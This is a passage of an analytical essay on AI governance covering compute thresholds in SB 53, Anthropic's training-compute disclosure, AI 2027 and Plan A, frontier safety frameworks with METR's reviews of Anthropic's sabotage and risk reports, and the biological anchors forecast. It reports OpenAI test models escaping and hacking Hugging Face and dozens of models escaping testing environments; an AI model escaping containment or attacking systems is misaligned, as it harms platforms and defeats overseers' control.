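Anthropic is subject to these laws, and the disclosure could serve its interests. It could give the company a reputation for training efficiently, and it could lead regulators to see the present threshold as too weak and turn to rules that the company helped to write. On the other hand, the figures show that the rule does not cover some of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company has asked for a stricter one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic has recommended a threshold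 of 10^25 since June and that he expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, sees the same proposal as a burden on Anthropic's smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily. He spoke four days before Anthropic published its figures. If he is right about the other leading models, a 10^26 threshold would cover their developers but not an equally capable, more efficient one.

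In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. McCandlish attributes this to the law's reliance on the compute threshold, but he also says that Anthropic does not know what other companies use in training, so his explanation is partly a guess. OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

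### The defenders' reply

Defenders of compute thresholds say that a filter does not have to measure risk precisely. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a two-stage system in which regulators use compute to decide which models to test, and restrict a model only if the tests show that it is dangerous. Without the first stage, every new model would need expensive testing, which most startups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

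This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. The answer is much weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the second stage never examines it. A crude first filter can therefore be useful if nearly all its mistakes are false alarms, but Anthropic's figures are evidence of dangerous models being missed. The article's case rested on the observation that the most advanced language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". It also proposed letting the threshold rise slowly. Both were reasonable in 2024, but by the end of 2026 the argument for lowering the threshold looked stronger.

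The gap may be smaller than it seems. The commenter who estimated the gains from new techniques points out that Anthropic's statement is about *most* of the year's models, so the largest may have used more compute. Under SB 53, as the National Law Review explains, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, any model above 10^26 operations. One large run is therefore enough to bring Anthropic under the law. But the law requires a report before release only for models above the threshold, so a company could release a smaller model with similar abilities without publishing one.

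Supporters can also lower the threshold or add a second test. The article suggested counting other kinds of compute, or covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, which it admitted was "a bit of a fudge". Heim and Koessler likewise recommended that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures if the link with risk weakened. California adopted a weaker version of this advice. The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting in 2027. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature acts.

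California's legislators knew about the weakness they were leaving in place. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a copy of the law in a public database, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require new legislation. However, the legislators did not anticipate that a large company's frontier model could fall below the compute threshold.

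### What the adoptions added

The adoptions are decent evidence for the administrative half of the argument. Legislative staff and government lawyers know whether a definition is simple enough to apply and whether a company can tell in advance that a law covers it. Several of them considered these questions, and SB 53's criteria show that they cared about the answers. Anyone who doubted that a compute threshold could work as a legal definition should have become more confident when the EU and California enacted one.

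The adoptions added very little evidence that compute identifies the dangerous models. A compute threshold would have the same administrative advantages even if compute did not predict danger, so legislators had good reasons to adopt one either way, and the likelihood ratio for this claim is close to 1. The ratio may be even closer to 1 for the specific figure of 10^26, because the later American texts repeated the figure from the first. Only the companies held the data that could have tested the figure, so Anthropic's one disclosure in December 2026 is better evidence about the threshold than the whole list of adopters.

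Enforcing the laws for longer might not have revealed the problem either. A company with no run above the threshold has nothing to report, so officials learn nothing from notifications about the models the rule misses. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the research centre where Heim and Koessler worked, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. That evidence will come mainly from models the law already covers. To check the threshold, officials would also need to test some models below it, perhaps a random sample.

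Heim and Koessler's analysis still looks sound for its time. They stated the limits of compute as a measure and compared it with the alternatives, and no one has yet shown that another measure would work better as an early filter. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly, which now looks less accurate. Within two years, the threshold was missing some of the most capable models. It is debatable whether that counts as gradual, but it fits Hooker's warning better than their reassurance.

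Since the hack, California has started to move beyond the filter. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing at every stage, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments. A former official of the federal AI safety institute was among the experts who advised on the recommendations. They bring back shutdown controls and independent oversight, which Newsom had vetoed in another form two years earlier. This looks like a policy window, although the incidents are also direct evidence that the risks are real.

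### AI 2027 and its most famous reader

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI companies automate programming and then AI research. Each generation of models helps build the next one faster, and the companies reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In one ending humanity loses control of AI, and in the other the leading company slows down in time to prevent this.

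AI 2027 is mostly a forecast and a causal claim about automated research. It left policy recommendations for later, so a government that believed all of it would still have had to work out what to do.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read AI 2027 and worried about the kind of developments it describes. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might go ahead anyway. AI 2027 presents the race with China as a cause of the disaster, while Vance treated it as a reason why stopping might be impossible. The scenario can support either conclusion, so the fact that Vance read it shows little about which one he accepted.

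Reading is the lowest level on the scale of adoption, and many things besides the forecast's quality could have brought the scenario to his attention. It was a vivid story, and US state legislators in the experiment engaged with stories as much as with expert information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had worked at OpenAI, which made him a credible messenger. It also came out when politicians were starting to look for an account of where AI was heading. These things would have helped an unsound forecast just as much.

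Some ideas in *AI 2027* may have spread without anyone adopting the scenario. California's November recommendations include the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This process is central to the scenario's plot, but researchers had discussed it for decades, and in its announcement the state attributed the proposal to recent incidents and the companies' own plans. The scenario's contribution is therefore impossible to isolate.

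### The forecasts and their revisions

The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Critics can't safely treat the first change as an admission of error, nor can supporters safely treat the second as a vindication. Forecasters who respond to evidence should move in both directions as the evidence changes, but forecasters who overreact to each new model will too. Telling them apart would require scoring a long list of their short-term predictions, written down in advance.

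The most detailed criticism was about the model behind the dates. In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal examined its code and equations. The model measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and gave considerable weight to a curve on which every doubling of that length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings, however many there are, has a limit:

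4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, almost regardless of the length of the tasks it can do today. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which had only limited support in the data. The authors accepted some of the criticism and later built a new model. The original model's equations were already public when Vance read the scenario, but his interest in it did not test whether they were sound.

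The scenario's record since then is mixed evidence too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents (AI systems that write software with little supervision) in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote the scenario. The prediction was a success, but a scenario with dozens of dated events has many chances to get one right. Someone who had extended the trend in AI programming tests might have made the same prediction without believing that automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year.

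A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. AI 2027 presents the sequence as one plausible path rather than as a prediction, so this low probability is not a fair criticism of it, and a reader has to judge its claims separately.

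In early December 2026, the year in the title of AI 2027 had not yet started, and even its end may not settle much. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10 percent. If it arrives, a reader who trusted them equally should think there is an 83 percent chance that the first forecaster has the better model. If it does not, the reader should think there is a 64 percent chance that the second does. The absence of superintelligence by the end of 2027 would therefore count against the faster forecast but would be far from refuting it.

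### The plan to delay superintelligence

In July 2026 the group published a sequel, Plan A, which does make recommendations. Axios' *First look* reports that it calls for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. AI companies would have to be open about everything except the trained models. The plan is a response to the scenario's forecast, since a slower timetable would give governments more time to prepare.

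Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen. Alexander gives a more strategic reason. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in crises, and that people who have a plausible plan ready shape the result. This is close to Kingdon's theory of policy windows. If a government does adopt Plan A after some future emergency, the timing will be weak evidence that the analysis was sound, because the authors prepared the plan for that kind of moment.

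Its claims are easier to test than those of the scenario. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The paper estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes a cheating government would use the other 1.5 percent to secretly build a dangerous military AI, and calculates that this would take somewhat more than a decade.

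On the forum thread about Anthropic's figures, backslashN worried that dangerous models might soon need so little compute that monitoring large clusters would not be enough. Plan A would also make advances in training methods public, which would help a hidden project. Another commenter thought the main effect would be to shorten how long the agreement could hold. The commenter who had estimated the gains from new techniques was less alarmed, arguing that the most dangerous capabilities may still need very large runs.

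As a rough calculation, suppose each improvement in methods cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three. Hidden chips that make up 1.5 percent of the supply have about one sixty-seventh of its computing power, so four improvements would more than close the gap. The hidden chips could then do what once took the entire supply in under four years if there were one improvement a year, or in more than eleven if there were one every three years. The first result is shorter than the plan's decade and the second is longer, though the calculation leaves out growth in the chip supply and the possibility that a secret project could not use every public method. The plan's timetable depends most on how fast the compute needed for training is falling across the industry, and Anthropic's figures do not settle that because they come from one company.

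## Two cases among laboratories and funders: safety frameworks and biological anchors

Laboratories and funders can act on a strategy idea without passing a law. A company's board can approve a safety policy at a single meeting, and a foundation can change what it pays for as soon as its leaders change their minds. Laboratories and funders also often help produce the ideas they adopt. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy while an evaluation group was still developing the general proposal behind it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably controlled most of the money for AI safety work, commissioned its own forecast of when very powerful AI would arrive.

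### Tying capabilities to safeguards

The evaluation group was ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later took the name METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it proposed that each company say in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with its current protections. Policies of this kind are now usually called frontier safety frameworks. The proposal has five parts:

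1. Limits: the company names the test results that would make further scaling unsafe.
2. Protections: it lists the safeguards it relies on below those limits.
3. Evaluation: it tests its models often enough to catch early warning signs.
4. Response: if a model passes a limit and the company can't improve its safeguards quickly, it pauses.
5. Accountability: outsiders can check whether the company is keeping its promises, and it can't quietly rewrite them.

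One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and prevent thieves from copying the trained model. If the developer can't keep users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it can't prevent theft, it should secure the model as well as it can and stop developing others like it until its security improves.

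METR wanted safety frameworks to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. This broad appeal helps build a coalition, but there is also an argument for the frameworks. The two groups disagree about what tests of future models will show, so both can accept a rule that stops development only if the tests find danger. The argument works only if the tests are accurate, and METR wrote that the science of such tests was very new and might not produce reliable warnings without constant false alarms.

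The proposal therefore depends on tests that detect danger in time, companies that stop when the test results require it, and safeguards that work. A company can adopt a framework without showing that any of these conditions is met.

### How the companies took it up

Anthropic (2023) put its policy into effect on 19 September, a week before METR published the general proposal. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired its own, and METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties. Anthropic, the first adopter, had therefore been developing the idea alongside its proposers rather than examining a finished proposal and accepting it.

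Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no more practical help than a search engine. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to write the level 4 safeguards before its models reached level 3.

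Anthropic's main reason for the policy was that if it had to solve a safety problem before it could train a larger model, commercial pressure would push it to solve the problem. It hoped that if other laboratories adopted the same standard, they would compete in a "race to the top". It also assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI argued that the study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far behind what was needed. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company said that existing models did not pose the risks the framework covered, but that it wanted to be ready for them. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish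 similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would largely set themselves.

Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so a weak source, counted 20 companies with published frameworks by December 2025. In 2023, METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. The number of adopters met that hope, but the strength of their policies is doubtful. SaferAI gave the major policies about 2 out of 5 for specificity, according to the same site.

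### Other reasons to adopt a framework

Governments were already asking for something like this. Before hosting an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. METR's proposal mentions that the British technology secretary and a California state senator had already discussed responsible scaling in public. A company that needed a policy to publish that autumn already had a format to use, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

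Voluntary rules might also forestall binding ones. The first version of METR's text, which survives as a forum post called *Responsible Scaling Policies*, described these policies as "one of the most promising paths forward". Some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering them as a good substitute for regulation, and a month later METR edited the page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. METR never claimed that frameworks would be enough, but a company could still cite its own framework as a reason not to regulate the industry.

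The record since then only partly supports this suspicion. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a safety framework, so the voluntary format became part of a binding law instead of preventing one. METR had predicted something similar, that voluntary policies would provide practice for later regulation. But the format may also have influenced which laws were possible. Lawmakers found it easier to require companies to publish and follow documents they already had than to impose the shutdown controls and audits in California's earlier bill, SB 1047.

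The format also suits firms because it lets them choose the limits, the tests and the safeguards. METR's proposal allows a company to keep scaling past its limits if it believes that rivals are creating unacceptable risks and has exhausted other ways of stopping them. The company would have to tell its staff, board and the government that it was doing this and that its scaling was no longer safe. This exception is a reasonable answer to the worry that careful companies will fall behind careless ones, but it also makes it much easier to promise a pause.

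METR wrote that adopting a policy should ideally be a strong signal that a company would recognise danger and react to it. That signal is reliable only if careless companies find it harder to send than careful ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies adopt 20 percent of the strict frameworks that advisers propose and 70 percent of the loose ones. A reader who thought a proposed framework was 40 percent likely to be strict should lower that to 16 percent on learning that a company adopted it, so adoption would count against the framework. A delayed release or an expensive security upgrade would be better evidence, because a loose framework would not have required either.

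People also moved between the organisations involved. METR credited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, with help on the proposal's framing and language. By October 2025, he was a co-author of a risk report at Anthropic. He has disclosed that his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, owns significant equity in the company. Moves like these can spread good practice, since the people who designed a policy know best how to carry it out. They also mean that an outsider should not count the proposal and its adoption as separate judgements.

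### What outside reviews found

To judge whether a framework keeps risk low, an outsider needs to know how dangerous the models are and what the risk would be without the framework. Anthropic has published more than most companies about how dangerous its models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's deployed models might autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They also explained that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly against serious misuse by people, so the framework had at least affected what the company did about misuse.

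Anthropic also let an outside organization, METR, review the pilot report and its successors with access to material that the public could not see. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic sent in March. The reviews of a later report on automated research followed the same pattern, and METR expected the public version to change as a result. Adoption has value as evidence when the adopter has checked the analysis, and an institution that revises its argument in response to criticism is doing some of that checking.

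Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the published reasoning did not adequately support this claim, although the claim could still have been true.

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed that section in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. In November, METR reviewed the report again and found that Anthropic had understated how much its AI development was speeding up.

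This is almost no evidence that the framework works. If models cannot yet cause a catastrophe by themselves, the risk is low with or without a framework, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The framework will really be tested when models are capable enough that only the safeguards keep the risk low, which is also when an undetected error would matter most.

METR proposed these policies and depends on companies for access, which should make it reluctant to find fault. Its criticism is therefore more persuasive than its praise. For the same reason, a company's favourable rating of itself is weak evidence.

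Outsiders also see only what companies choose to release. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the August report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had set up a review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. In December 2025, *Wired* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy.

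Screening can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose that half of a company's internal studies reach favourable conclusions, and that it publishes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Then 75 percent of its published studies are favourable. A government that read all of them and found no mistakes would still overestimate how often the company's studies reach favourable conclusions.

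### The biological anchors estimate

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, which had about $20 billion to give away, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her 169-page draft report was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

Cotra forecast *transformative AI*, which she defined as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20 to 30 percent a year instead of 2 to 3 percent. Her method compares how much computation such a model would need with how much a developer could afford:

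1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train the model using the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10^23.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how quickly computing will get cheaper and how much companies will spend on a single training run.
4. Find the year in which the largest affordable run is big enough.

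Nobody knew the answer to the first step, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, the "anchors". These are her middle estimates.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Time for better algorithms to halve the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network learning tasks that take seconds | 10^31 | 3 years |
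| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network learning tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network learning tasks that take years | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 2 years |

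Cotra gave each anchor a weight. As Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in its summary, the weights add up to 90 percent, and the other 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. If w is an anchor's weight, the forecast for a given year is roughly

P(transformative AI by that year) = sum over anchors of w × P(operations needed by then ≤ operations affordable by then)

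*Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, estimates that training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. The biological anchors report assumed that companies might eventually spend a trillion dollars or more on a training run. Better hardware and algorithms would have to make the run a million times cheaper, or about 20 halvings, to bring its cost down to a trillion.

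The result was a wide spread of dates. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls the 2020 estimates as about a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly later estimates of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

It is hard to say how far Open Philanthropy adopted these dates. When Cotra posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) for comment, she asked readers not to share it widely because its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, called the report the most informative forecast available, despite its many uncertain assumptions, and reached similar dates overall. This is the second level of adoption, public endorsement by someone with standing.

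### Yudkowsky's two criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). The essay is a series of imagined conversations that begins in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to how much an unknown future design will need.

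Yudkowsky also noted that the report's median was 30 years away. According to Platt's Law, a half-joking rule, forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. If forecasters choose that distance whatever the evidence, another 30-year forecast adds no evidence about the date.

Karnofsky replied that the report was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If a crude method of training becomes affordable by 2050, someone will probably have found a cheaper method by then. This argument supports using the report to set a rough upper limit on the date, but it makes the median less useful for predicting when AI will arrive.

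In December 2025, Yudkowsky charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that Open Philanthropy and its allies in the effective altruism movement had held badly reasoned beliefs about when AI would come and how likely it was to ruin humanity. He wrote that those beliefs "were in control of funding". His examples were Cotra's median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. He recalled staff telling him that these represented the views that would decide whether MIRI received grants.

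Yudkowsky asked for evidence against this. He wanted to know whether people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He did not think it would be enough for the foundation to have tolerated dissent or invited dissenters to give talks.

### What the defenders replied

One commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted that a 30-year median and a 10 percent chance of ruin were a fair summary of the foundation's views around 2020. But the commenter thought these views had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people prefer to work on scenarios in which AI comes soon and the danger is high, where they think they can do more good.

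A median date doesn't show how much of a grant's expected benefit depends on AI arriving early. Suppose a foundation's median date is 30 years away, but it thinks that AI has a 15 percent chance of arriving within 16 years and that a grant would do five times as much good if it did. Then 47 percent of the grant's expected benefit comes from the early scenario.

Some evidence suggests that the foundation did reason this way. Another commenter quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a more than 10 percent chance of very advanced AI by 2036 was important to making AI such a high priority. The commenter also believed that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, but gave no breakdown of grants.

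Staff also disagreed with one another, and this could affect grants. Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, describes a process at the foundation designed to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. Effective altruists in Oxford also expected advanced AI earlier than Yudkowsky implied. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, reported that in 2017 eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute had written down their median dates, which ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034.

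Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder who pays for research "just in case" gets papers that do more harm than good, because researchers know who pays them and those with unwelcome views may never get a grant. The first commenter had seen the foundation try to prevent this, when a staff member refused to reveal a belief for fear that grantees would adopt it. The refusal is better evidence that the foundation meant to avoid influencing grantees than that it succeeded, since it had already published a 169-page report that indicated its views.

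A grant database could settle some of the dispute if staff had recorded when each grant assumed AI would arrive. Outsiders could then check whether money went to plans that made sense only if AI came early. Recollections from people on either side are a poor substitute, and several describe confidential conversations.

### Which inputs failed

Scott Alexander examined the forecast again in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about the most disputed part, that more computation would keep producing better AI. Her projections for spending and the price of computing had also been close. Yet by then most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the report had given less than a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by the midpoint of that range.

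The main error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's halving times imply that better methods make each operation 22 to 41 percent more useful every year. According to later data from Epoch AI, the real gain was about 200 percent a year, so the computation needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months. Combined with the growth in computing power, these gains made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold in Cotra's model.

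Small differences in growth rate add up over many years. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to 10^35, near the middle of the anchors, requires a trillion-fold increase, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the 2042 implied by the slower rate because this calculation leaves out the larger anchors and the slower spending growth she expected later. When another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch's figures into a 2023 version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

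Cotra had taken the figure mainly from one paper, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 program that classified images. That amount halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, because researchers can improve performance on a narrow task with a clear score more easily than they can improve a general ability. Later research suggested that the halving time should have been shorter instead, because progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and much faster at the frontier.

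Does this make the report unsound, or only incorrect? Cotra had a reason for the adjustment, and she had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. But the whole forecast depended on it. The critic Nostalgebraist had pointed out that the evidence for it was thin, and the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had argued that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs like this as fixed numbers. So the report's spread of dates, which defenders cite in its favour, was too narrow, and readers could have found the reason at the time.

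Other critics think the problem is more fundamental. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from 2026, compares the report to a rough estimate made by multiplying several guesses. If there are five guesses, each off by a factor of about two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the result is worthless, and averaging it with others like it does not help. The author sees the evolution anchor as a warning sign because nematode worms account for most of the computation it counts.

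A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* found a more specific flaw. To compare machine learning with the brain, Cotra used comparisons between human technology and nature, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these would have come out about the same 20 years earlier or 20 years later, so they could not be used to judge how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

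Defenders can reply that most of the anchors hardly matter. Alexander found that if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days, the model's estimates barely change. He could not tell whether this was good design or luck. An input that anyone can now measure has proved wrong, but we can't yet say that the forecast was wrong about the date. Alexander compared the forecast's median date with newer forecasts, which could turn out to be too early.

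### A funder as judge of its own commission

An Astral Codex Ten commenter suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion in advance, so that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, another number might have shifted until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter did not accuse anyone of deliberate deception.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put his own estimates into Cotra's biological anchors spreadsheet around 2020 and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions rather than merely confirming them. Both could be right, because a model can help someone reason clearly even when its conclusion depends on their judgement.

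The report's estimate was also close to what the foundation already believed. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of very advanced AI by 2036 above 10 percent. Four years later a colleague's long calculation gave about 15 percent. Karnofsky may have judged well in 2016, or the author and reviewers may have found a familiar number easy to accept. We can't tell which from the foundation's agreement with the report, because we would expect it to agree in either case.

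When a funder adopts research it commissioned, that is weaker evidence that the research is sound than when a ministry adopts a stranger's paper it could have ignored. The funder chooses the question, the author and most of the reviewers, and decides whether to publish, so it has several chances to make the conclusions acceptable before acting on them.

The funder may nevertheless know the work better than any outsider. Cotra spent more than a year on the report, which went through an internal review before she posted it. David Roodman wrote his criticisms in April 2020, five months before the report appeared, and they are now in a public folder of reviews, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Few officials who cite strategy papers ever examine one so closely, and most institutions don't publish their reviewers' criticisms.

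How informative this review is depends partly on what happens when a report fails it. The check in the earlier examples passes 80 percent of sound reports and 30 percent of unsound ones, so a single pass raises confidence that a report is sound from 40 to 64 percent. If the funder lets the author submit the report up to three times without fixing any real flaw, and each verdict is independent, 99 percent of sound reports and 66 percent of unsound ones eventually pass, and confidence rises only to 50 percent. Revision that removes real flaws would make the final report better, but a reader who sees only the published version cannot tell whether the author removed them. A public folder of early criticisms helps because the reader can check whether the author answered them.

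Review also does little to catch mistakes that the author and reviewers share. Cotra knew of only two papers that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically. A careful colleague checking the estimate of that progress in 2020 would have turned to the same two papers, so the check would have added almost no information about the most important input.

Open Philanthropy may still be less responsible for the error than Yudkowsky suggests. In 2020, Cotra predicted training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025. In 2022, a group of forecasters with strong track records predicted that the largest run of 2024 would cost only $35 million. Yudkowsky suspects that such forecasters also sensed what the foundation wanted to hear, but their estimate was far below the foundation's own. More likely, nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI in those years, including people with no grants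 to protect.

The report's influence on grants is a separate question from its accuracy. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority by 2016, so the report cannot have caused that choice, and the foundation might have funded much the same work without it. Cotra's model probably influenced other forecasters more than it influenced grants. Kokotajlo regards his later work on early dates as building on the model, so even those who now disagree most with Cotra's median are not a wholly independent check on the method.

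## Arguments over how to weigh influence in judging research

The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines was partly about whether a forecast had steered grants. People in AI strategy also disagree about how far influence should count in favour of a piece of research. A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement:

value = r × [p·b − (1 − p)·h]

Here r is how much the research raises the chance that an institution acts on its idea, and p is the probability that the idea is correct. Acting on a correct idea brings benefit b, and acting on an incorrect one does harm h. Suppose the imagined register of training runs does 10 units of good if it works. If it fails, it does 12 units of harm by using up parliament's attention and leaving ministers believing that someone is watching the dangerous models.

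| Probability that the idea is correct (p) | Value if r = 0.05 | Value if r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| 0.545 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

More influence makes research more valuable when p is above 12/22, or about 0.545, and more harmful when p is below it, so a persuasive author with a probably wrong idea does more damage than an obscure one. Research that changes nobody's actions has no value under this formula, however good it is.

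The formula assumes that research influences adopters equally whether its idea is right or wrong. If adopters check ideas before acting, and a correct idea raises the chance of action twice as much as an incorrect one, the break-even point falls to 0.375. A high likelihood ratio therefore makes influence safer and also better evidence that the idea is correct.

### The case for counting influence

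Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. His seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) argues that the field does too much research and too little advocacy. He thinks good technical safety methods mostly spread by themselves because engineers want reliable models, but policy ideas do not, because companies fight rules that would cost them money and Congress has little time. He imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, which leaves one hour a year for each proposal.

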